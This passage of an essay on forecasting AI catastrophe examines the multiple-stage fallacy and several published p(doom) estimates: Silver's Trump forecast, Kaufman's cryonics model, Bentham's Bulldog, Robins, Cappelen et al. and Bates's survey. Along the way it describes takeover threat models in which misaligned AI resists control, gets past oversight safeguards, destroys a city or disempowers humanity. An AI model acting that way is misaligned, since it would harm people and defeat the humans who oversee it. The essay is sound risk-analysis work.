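Yudkowsky wrote his criticism in March 2016, when Trump still had two stages to go. He accepted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people. But he objected that Silver's stages implied only a 25% chance even after Trump had passed the first four. He called the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it by listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. People can do this with almost any event, including events that later happen.

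In his view the main error is that forecasters don't update on the earlier stages having happened. Three stages with a hidden common cause show how much this matters. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds Republican voters badly want a candidate like Trump, and he has a 90% chance at every stage. In the other half they don't, and he has a 10% chance at every stage. A forecaster who can't tell which world this is will give each stage, taken alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. But the true chance of passing all three is:

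0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer with the right inputs. There is a 45% chance that voters are keen and Trump passes the first stage, and a 5% chance that they are reluctant and he passes. A forecaster who sees him pass should therefore be 90% sure that voters are keen, which raises Trump's chance of passing the second stage to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

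| Stages already passed | Chance that voters are keen | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 82% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% |

The product of the last column is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%.

The gap widens with more stages. Over six, the same assumptions give Trump a 26.6% chance, about 17 times Silver's figure. If a forecaster starts with only a one-in-five chance that voters are keen, Trump's chance of passing all six stages is 10.6%, within the range that Silver later endorsed. But if he passes the first four, his chance of passing the last two is 81%, because those successes make it very unlikely that voters are reluctant. If the stages were independent coin flips, that chance would be only 25%. A forecaster could therefore have thought Trump a long shot in August and the clear favorite in March.

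Silver certainly knew the chain rule. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty is psychological, in that forecasters change their minds much less when they imagine Trump winning four stages than when they watch him do it.

Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* notes that success at one stage of a campaign can also reduce the chance of success at the next. Early wins for Trump, for example, might have united his opponents behind a single rival. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure could raise the probability of the later stages by showing that AI systems are hard to control, and lower it by giving governments a strong reason to act. If the second effect is stronger, a forecaster who treats the stages as independent will overestimate the risk.

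Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid high probabilities. In March the market's 74% had to break down into something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without a market price to back them up, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that things people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who never gives any stage more than 90% can't give more than 53% to an outcome with six stages, or more than 8% to one with 24, so someone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

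The remaining error is to treat optional stages as required. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Suppose Silver had put the chance of such a fight at 30% and Trump's chance of winning it at 50%. Trump's chance of getting through the sixth stage should then have been 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. That change alone would have raised the forecast only from 1.6% to 2.7%, so Yudkowsky seems right that this error mattered little to Silver's number. It would have mattered more if several stages were optional. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam doubt that failing any one stage had to end a campaign, and Trump did lose Iowa.

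### Whether it is a fallacy

The chain rule is valid, so if the inputs are right, the product is right, however many stages there are. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore misleading if people take it to mean that any long multiplication must be wrong, and some do use it that way to dismiss estimates whose inputs they haven't examined. Yudkowsky actually claims that people choose the inputs so badly that they shouldn't use the method at all. Establishing that would take many forecasts, and he offered two examples, only one of which had an outcome to check.

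A single outcome can't settle much about a 2% forecast either. If Silver made fifty such forecasts and they were all sound, we would expect one of the fifty events to happen. Trump's victory favors a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by six to one, so someone who initially thought the 2% forecaster ten times as likely to be right should still lean slightly toward him. Silver raised this difficulty himself, as Business Insider reports, but still concluded that his early forecasts were overconfident. The better evidence against his stages is that they gave 17 candidates a combined 27% chance of winning the nomination, and that they implied 25% for Trump in March, when bettors gave him 74%.

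Refusing to break an outcome into steps can also lead to errors. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, though every added detail makes it less probable (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy). They also underestimate how long a project will take because they don't think through everything that has to go right. Listing the stages makes them consider each requirement.

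In 2016, forecasters who distrusted Silver's stages could look at polls. AI takeover has no comparable source of evidence, so a person who refuses to divide p(doom) into steps usually relies on an overall impression. Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't include any evidence that such impressions are more accurate than estimates made in steps.

### Jeff Kaufman's cryonics model

Yudkowsky's other example was *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. One of Kaufman's friends put the chance of success below one in a million, while other people he knew guessed one in two, and none of them gave reasons. Kaufman decided he would pay the $300 or so a year for cryonics if the odds of success were better than 1 in 33. He then listed 31 ways it could fail, from botched paperwork to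 the collapse of society. *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, a version of the post with his numbers filled in, puts the chance of success at 1 in 567.

Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he gave only a 5% chance that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that had got so far would probably have cheap computers. He had left out alternative routes because he saw only one realistic path, and he put the chance of reviving the body under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his threshold before he built the model.

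This answers the charge that Kaufman multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but it is less clear that he updated far enough. His numbers imply a chance of about 3% that a customer gets frozen properly and stays frozen. One commenter pointed out that if this happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful. People in that world would probably work harder on revival. Yet Kaufman gave a 50% chance that nobody would ever develop the technology to read a frozen brain, assuming that reading one is possible at all. He agreed that such worlds are very hard to imagine, and that this difficulty is a reason to take these predictions less seriously.

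His first version also had large entries for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. Without them, the chance of success rises from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 147. Another commenter objected to the 86% chance that something would go wrong in getting a customer frozen, because real cases fail much less often. Kaufman answered that part of the 86% covers things nobody can observe yet, such as whether freezing preserves everything that makes up a person. That is fair, but without the two entries of this kind, the others still come to 66%.

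Kaufman later tried a revised list of 24 questions on a group of people traveling back from a meetup. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives the results for him and five others. Kelly, the most optimistic, ended up with a 65% chance of success, and Kaufman with 1 in 1,500. So a long list doesn't force everyone to a tiny answer, though Kelly's result requires an average of about 98% per step. They disagreed most over whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. Kelly put the chance that they don't at 0%, while Kaufman put it at 95%, largely because of what a neuroscientist had written online. Anyone who wanted to settle the dispute would know to start with that question, as with the reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

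To show that the method works in general, Kaufman gave the example of businesses that estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He says multiplying the rates for each step does much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often count how many people complete each step, and no one can do that for cryonics or AI takeover. The comparison therefore supports multiplying but is little evidence about the quality of the estimates being multiplied.

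Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method for AI timelines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Their conditional probabilities ranged from 16% to 95% and multiplied to 0.4%. They noted that careful use of the method gives lower values than people often suppose. Yudkowsky would agree, but would consider this a flaw in the method. To decide who is right in this case, a reader has to consider how likely each step would be if the earlier ones had succeeded.

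### Long lists of routes

The opposite error is to list many ways for something to happen, give each a small chance and combine them into a large one. A forecaster who lists 100 independent routes and won't go below 1% for any of them gets 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who says a 2.6% estimate of AI doom rests on the multiple-stage fallacy, gives an example with the same arithmetic, in which humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century. A 99% chance of surviving any given year implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, though 99% may sound like a modest guess.

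Hidden common causes matter here too, but they have the reverse effect. In Lifland's example, ten AI developers each had an independent 10% risk of releasing a dangerous system, so there was a 65% chance that at least one would. Suppose instead that the developers all use similar safety methods, which fail in one world in eight. Each developer has an 80% chance of releasing a dangerous system in that world and no chance in the others. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system falls to 12.5%, and adding another hundred developers would barely change it.

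People also tend to judge an outcome more likely when it is split into separate possibilities. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others, who judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, gave figures that added up to 73%. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a similar result for diagnoses. Participants judged each diagnosis on a list of possible ones, and their probabilities added up to more than 100%, although only one could be correct. The excess was larger when the list was longer. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier experiments, found that on most questions people's probabilities depended on how the researchers divided up the options.

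A long list of routes may still be an improvement, because people forget possibilities that nobody mentions. But whoever writes the list can strongly influence the answer. In a comment on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky said he could make cryonics sound almost certain to work by lumping all the failures into one or two categories and dividing the paths to success into many. Soares showed the same is true of AI with his list of conditions for survival.

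### Checks on a staged derivation

Anyone who presents a staged estimate, or wants to test someone else's, can do the following:

- For each stage, describe the most likely way that the earlier ones came true, and only then choose a probability. With cryonics, this means picturing a world where the industry has thrived for decades.
- State the probability that would remain after the first few stages. Silver's method gave 25% after four. Carlsmith's gives 38% once misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who finds such a figure absurd has found a bad input, even if the final product looks sensible.
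- Ask what happens if a stage fails. If the outcome could still occur, add the probability of getting there another way.
- Estimate the opposite outcome in stages as well. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe from one list and 22% for survival from another has 73% left to explain.
- Merge some stages, split others and see whether the answer moves. It is best to ask people who haven't seen the first result.
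- Compare any part of the chain with an observed rate, if there is one, as the commenter did with Kaufman's 86%.
- Look for inputs that reflect caution instead of evidence. A row of figures between 40% and 60% is a warning sign, and so is a large entry for "other."
- When adding up alternative routes, identify what they have in common. If they all require a misaligned superintelligence, their total can't exceed the probability of getting one.

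## The 2.6% estimate and the case for near certainty

Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would happen. Lifland and Soares wanted forecasters to ask how people would survive, and several writers have since built estimates that way, by listing the things that could save humanity and multiplying the chances that each fails. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nothing on such a list would work if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods, so anyone giving a more optimistic estimate has to answer their argument.

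### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. Its thesis, which Lawfare quotes, is conditional. If any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They reach it in roughly these steps:

- Developers can't choose an AI's goals because, as Carlsmith also argued, different goals can produce the same behavior in training. An AI that they train to paint a barn red may end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colors or some mixture of these.
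- Greater intelligence makes the mismatch worse. A smarter AI has more ways to satisfy its drives, and the best of them may look nothing like what it did in training. Like Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution.
- Whatever the AI wants, people are in the way, because they can interfere with its plans and they use resources that it could use.
- The AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use technology that we didn't know was possible, as when the Aztecs faced guns.
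- People get no second attempt. Engineers usually learn by tinkering, but methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone.

None of these steps establishes whether anyone will build such a system. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. He says the authors find that question hard to call, and that MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. A person can therefore accept the whole argument and have a moderate p(doom). Someone who is 99% sure of the thesis, but sees only a 60% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this way, gets about 59% from this route. Soares's 77% from Carlsmith's short argument also allowed for the chance that the systems don't arrive by 2070, and it implied about 90% if they do.

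Yudkowsky and Soares argue for near certainty without multiplying probabilities. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they see loss of control as the "one easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to predict. They compare it to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. We can be sure Stockfish will win without predicting a single move. If they are right, the steps share a common cause, the AI's superior intelligence, and a forecaster who gives each step a cautious probability and multiplies them will get too low an answer, as Silver did with Trump.

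According to Harms, Yudkowsky also avoids giving a number because his overall estimates have been very unstable and he doesn't know how to calibrate them. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind that figure.

To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs five steps, someone has to be about 99% sure of each, on average, given the ones before. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with this title should have been full of evidence. Harms defends the book as an introduction for the general public. He says that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, since the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.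 Readers can judge the five steps, which are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but they can't check that experience, so whether they move from "likely" to "nearly certain" depends on how much they trust the authors' judgment.

### Five chances to survive

A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent it. Each probability in the table is conditional on everything earlier in the list having failed.

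| What could save us | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods that work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A misaligned AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

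The multiplication is correct: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0259.

Bentham's Bulldog expects ordinary training to work because developers reward friendly behavior directly, in many settings, and have so far got mostly friendly models. If it fails, researchers can still run experiments on AI systems, examine their inner workings, build lie detectors for them and get help from weaker AI. He thinks a misaligned AI would probably try something terrible before it was strong enough to succeed, and that people would react as they did to nuclear power after Chernobyl. He cut the figure in the last row from 30% to 20% after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer, which raised his overall estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%.

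He uses simple arithmetic to argue against near certainty. If each of the five protections has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is only 59%. At 80% each, it is about a third. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims 95% or more, but a third is about 13 times his own estimate. His 2.6% comes mostly from the two alignment stages, which together divide the risk by 11, rather than from the number of stages. If alignment were certain to fail, his other three numbers would give 29%.

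Harms thinks that Bentham's Bulldog counted the same evidence at both alignment stages. The third row applies only if training AI in varied settings has failed to make it safe, yet Bentham's Bulldog lists such training again among his reasons for hope. Harms would merge the two rows, which together give a 91% chance that somebody solves alignment. A reader who accepts 70% for each row may still doubt 91%. If the failure of ordinary training suggests that alignment is hard, the chance that better methods work should be lower. Changing it from 70% to 30% raises the estimated chance of extinction from 2.6% to 6%.

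Harms also divides the shutdown into parts. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% for each part, the chance of a shutdown is about a third instead of 60%. That change alone would raise the 2.6% estimate to 4.4%, and combining it with the lower chance for better methods gives 10%. But Harms is using the method he objects to. One horrifying attack could make all the later parts much more likely, and 80% may be too low for some of them.

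His better point is that a future in which people ban superintelligence in time agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, because they want a ban. If we remove the first and fourth rows, the remaining numbers give a 7.2% chance of doom when someone builds superintelligence and nobody stops it. This is the figure to compare with Harms's guess of 99% for Yudkowsky, and nearly all of the difference comes from alignment. Harms also calls anyone who gives less than 5%, assuming that someone builds superintelligence, overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is 2.9% if we count the chance of a later shutdown, which is below that threshold, and 7.2% if we don't.

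Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, and Harms quotes his defense. Bentham's Bulldog says that he explicitly assumed the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks his estimate differs from Silver's forecast because a candidate who had won the first few stages would very likely win the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that nobody had caught might still be unable to kill everyone.

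In conversation with Harms, he clarified that his 10% for never building superintelligent agents covers the period until "the very distant future." He also agreed that today's models seem safe more because they aren't very agentic, meaning they do little on their own initiative, than because they are nice. This weakens his main evidence for the second row, since the systems in question would be agents. Asked for the smallest event that might provoke a shutdown, he suggested the first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise. The Hugging Face break-in was neither, and it hasn't led to a ban.

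Harms also qualified his criticism of the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers people rate highly, would be enough for alignment. He later added a note that Bentham's Bulldog may have used the term for ordinary alignment methods in general, in which case much of the criticism would not apply.

### Eleven claims and three corrections

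Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, has a list of eleven claims and says that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. After debating him, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, went through the list and gave his probability that each claim is true:

- 15% that artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive by 2040;
- 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness;
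- 20% that people would identify and stop a misaligned system;
- 50% that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe, mainly because it may be aligned by default (40%);
- 20% that researchers can align a superintelligence if it isn't aligned by default;
- 80% that things go well once a superintelligence is aligned;
- 1% each that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, that it won't be a physical threat, and that an unaligned superintelligence will spare us.

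Robins treated one of the remaining two claims as a repeat and the other as irrelevant. He combined the rest in a flowchart and got 30.63%. The probabilities along the misaligned AI route multiply to about 18.5%, so the other 12 points appear to come from futures in which people align a superintelligence and things still go badly, for instance under a dictator. He says his 80% chance of a good outcome if superintelligence is aligned is "based on nothing but vibes," so two decimal places overstate the precision of his total.

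He then reduced the 30.63% to 2.76%, a factor of about 11, using three general pieces of evidence. He multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom have all failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is far lower, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials act as if they expect to survive.

Robins calls these numbers Bayes factors, but he applied them incorrectly. A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing some evidence if doom is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if doom is not. It multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% means odds of 0.4416 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.09, gives 0.0397 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8%.

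The error is small in his case but would be large for a pessimist. One of his readers noticed that his method can't give more than 9%, whatever someone thinks of the eleven claims, so even a person certain of doom would end up at 9%.

The factors have other problems. Superforecasters may partly rely on the confidence of AI companies, so including both could count the same evidence twice. Another reader pointed out that the 0.12% Robins quotes for superforecasters comes from a study that deliberately recruited skeptics. A government official wrote that Robins greatly overestimates what senior officials know about new risks, and advised him to drop that evidence. Developers' behavior is also weaker evidence now that people such as Hubinger publicly warn of extinction while continuing to work at the labs. Without the third factor, the correct calculation gives 6.2%.

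Another reader got about 30% from the same list, which sounds like a fundamental disagreement. In fact, the only input this reader adjusted made doom less likely. Robins was then giving 15% for alignment by default, and the reader raised it to 20%. The reader also removed the 2040 deadline and ignored the chance that aligned AI goes badly:

0.99³ × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 30%

The reader's answer is 11 times Robins's because it leaves out the three corrections. The reader took 30% as an upper bound on the chance that AI ever causes doom. So the two agreed fairly well about AI but disagreed about how far to defer to superforecasters and developers.

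Before he started, Robins believed his p(doom) was between 1% and 5%. He admits that readers should be suspicious when a long argument reaches the conclusion its author started with, and says he tried to keep an open mind. Still, someone who expects an answer in that range has little reason to recheck a calculation that produces 2.76%.

Robins's figure is close to the 2.6% from Bentham's Bulldog only by coincidence. His estimate covers the years to 2040 and includes people misusing AI. As a utilitarian, he doesn't count it as doom if AI rules over people and treats them well. The Bentham's Bulldog estimate has no deadline, covers only misaligned AI and counts permanent disempowerment as doom. Because the two estimates are for different events, they aren't independent support for an average of "about 2.7%".

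### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) set out the same approach more systematically in *AI Survival Stories*. They start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of the premises is false.

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard. Against this, AI systems may speed up AI research, and millions of AI systems that are only as clever as people could be dangerous enough.
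- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But companies and countries are in a race, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- Alignment: powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying us. However, AI systems and people may compete for resources, and systems that people try to control may resist.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Here the difficulty is that safety has to be almost perfect, while each new ability may bring a period in which the existing safeguards don't work.

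Cappelen and colleagues define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. They consider a period of a few thousand years.

To get p(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people:

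| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The range is so wide because disagreements about each protection multiply. The pessimist thinks each protection is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and over four protections this becomes a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. This is the difference in the chance of destruction, though Cappelen and colleagues describe it as a difference in the chance of survival. The chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues also give a 24–81% chance of destruction for someone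 who gives each survival story a probability between 5% and 25%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five stories rather than four.

These slips don't affect their main conclusion, that p(doom) is at least 5% on any reasonable view, which they support with an example. Suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep p(doom) under 5%, we would then need to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will save us if the plateaus don't. Cappelen and colleagues think this forces optimists into strong claims. But we can reach 75% by giving alignment and oversight a 50% chance each, and 80% by giving each plateau about 55%. Those numbers are close to the moderate optimist's, and few people would call them extreme. The example shows that a p(doom) of 0.1% requires high confidence in at least one of the four, but it doesn't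 rule out a p(doom) of 4%.

The long period also makes the plateaus seem less likely to hold. A person might think there is a 50% chance that technical barriers hold until 2100, but almost no chance that they hold for 3,000 years. Lowering that input from 50% to 5% would raise the moderate optimist's answer from 6.25% to 11.9%. Readers therefore can't take a figure for this century from the table, even if one of its rows matches their views.

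The four protections also affect each other. Cappelen and colleagues point out that hostile AI would make both alignment and oversight harder, so anyone who assumes alignment has failed should probably lower the chance that oversight will succeed. If the moderate optimist lowered that chance from 50% to 20%, p(doom) would be 10%.

Oversight that works well on early AI systems could also reduce the chance of the shutdown that Bentham's Bulldog relies on. The philosophers imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The philosophers want researchers to prepare to turn accidents into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may hardly change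 the chance of a ban.

### Routes that a total leaves out

If a list of protections leaves out something that would have saved us, the estimated probability of doom is too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention several unusual possibilities, such as rival misaligned systems holding each other in check or people merging with AI, and suggest that a fuller calculation could include an entry for other survival stories.

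The estimate is too low if any item on the list wouldn't be enough to save us. Bentham's Bulldog treats aligned AI as the end of the danger from misalignment, which is true by definition, but people could use an obedient AI to kill or subjugate everyone. He puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If that 8% doesn't overlap with his 2.6%, his p(doom) is between 10% and 11%, roughly four times the figure people quote. Harms adds that one hostile system might do enormous damage even if nearly all the others were aligned, and that people could lose power gradually through economic competition.

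One way to avoid missing a route is to define categories that cover every possibility. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for events in which AI contributes to the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who. This gives five categories, each with a story to illustrate it:

- Nobody intends it. Machines take over the economy and politics, farmland goes to solar panels, and people starve.
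- States intend it. Countries program drones to retaliate automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war.
- Institutions intend it. A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease to force a negotiation.
- Individuals intend it. Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed the flaws.
- AI systems intend it. They take control, build an economy that doesn't need people and then use the remaining people as raw material.

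An attack counts as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only some people and the deaths spread. Critch and Tsimerman put a scenario that fits more than one category in the earliest, so the categories don't overlap and a forecaster can add their probabilities. They give no probabilities themselves, but someone who assigned 3% to the last category and 1% to each of the others would get 7%. Using the probabilities of the five stories instead would be a mistake, because each story is only one of many in its category. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out infertility and falling birth rates, so humanity could go extinct without any of the five categories applying.

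Engineers use fault trees for a similar purpose. They start with a disaster and work backward, using "and" to join events that must all happen and "or" to join alternatives. In 2016, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew one for catastrophes from superintelligence, using routes that other researchers had described. They focused on AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Even with perfect inputs, a probability from such a tree would leave out superintelligence built in some other way, as well as Critch and Tsimerman's drone war, which doesn't require superintelligence.

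Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write down what a missing route does to the total. Let E be an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, for example because people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and can never take them back. Suppose C has a probability of 10%, Q is 80%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 3%. The total is 2% + 3%, or 5%. Someone who examined only catastrophes would report 2%, assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the last term is zero.

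Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, but the equation makes it easier to see what other estimates leave out. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, require a trillion dollars of damage before people lose power. Even if all his inputs are right, their product is only a lower bound, because it excludes a peaceful and gradual takeover.

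## A 1.6% estimate and uncertainty about the premises

The estimates so far mostly give each premise a single number. The health economist Alex Bates (2022) instead used a range of answers for each premise in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates concluded that once AGI has been invented, the chance of an out-of-control AI causing an existential catastrophe is about 1.6%. Averaging the same answers for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Bates attributed the difference to uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the kind of average used.

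The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential because it loses control of AGI. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. FTX then went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with smaller prizes, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists Bates's essay as a $25,000 third-prize winner. The judges said they did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

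### The survey and the simulation

Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey questions followed Carlsmith's six premises, with two changes to fit the contest. Bates dropped the premise about timelines, because the contest question assumes AGI, and added one to exclude catastrophes that somebody orders an AI to cause.

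| Premise, assuming the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
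| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts were more pessimistic mainly about disempowerment, which is also where Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most.

Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer to each premise at random and multiplied the six answers, so a single run could combine the views of six people. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates's preferred conclusion is that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The 1.6% is one kind of average of the 5,000 results.

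Low results are common because later answers in the chain can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no signs of alien civilizations. In its simplified example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined published estimates at random, the mean number of detectable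 civilizations in our galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100, but there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one.

### The mean and the typical case

A smaller example shows how using ranges for the premises affects a probability of doom. Suppose that catastrophe requires three independent premises to be true, and that each is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.9 or 0.01. This gives eight equally likely combinations.

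| Premises at 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 0.81% |
| One | 3 | 0.009% |
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |

The mean risk is 9.4%, but in seven of the eight combinations the risk is below 1%. The one combination in which every premise is at 0.9 contributes 97% of the mean. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is about 0.4%.

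The mean is the probability of catastrophe given our uncertainty. If 1,000 planets faced this danger, with the combinations equally common among them, we would expect about 94 catastrophes, 91 of them on the 125 planets where all three premises have a probability of 0.9. The median is the risk on a typical planet. It can therefore be true both that we probably live in a world with a risk below 1% and that our chance of catastrophe is 9.4%.

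Replacing single numbers with ranges doesn't lower the mean, provided that the premises are independent and each single number was the mean of its range. The mean for each premise here is 0.455, and 0.455³ is 9.4%, which matches the table. The same holds in Bates's survey, where the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated results was about 9.6%. At a reader's request, Bates also multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to each premise and got 9.7%. The small difference is probably due to missing answers. The simulation was useful for showing the spread, but multiplying the premises' means would have been enough to estimate the mean result.

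The "true probability" of a premise has no obvious meaning when the event happens at most once. One reader of the essay objected that a probability of a probability is just a single probability, so a coin flip between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction is an 18% chance. Another replied that the two levels make sense if we specify what the first probability is about. For example, we might be unsure how hard alignment is and give a different risk for each level of difficulty. A range is then a list of the probabilities we would give after learning some specific fact, but the essay never specifies which fact.

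### Rules for averaging opinions

Suppose that one person puts the chance of doom at 1% and another at 50%. The arithmetic mean adds the two and divides by two, which gives 25.5%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

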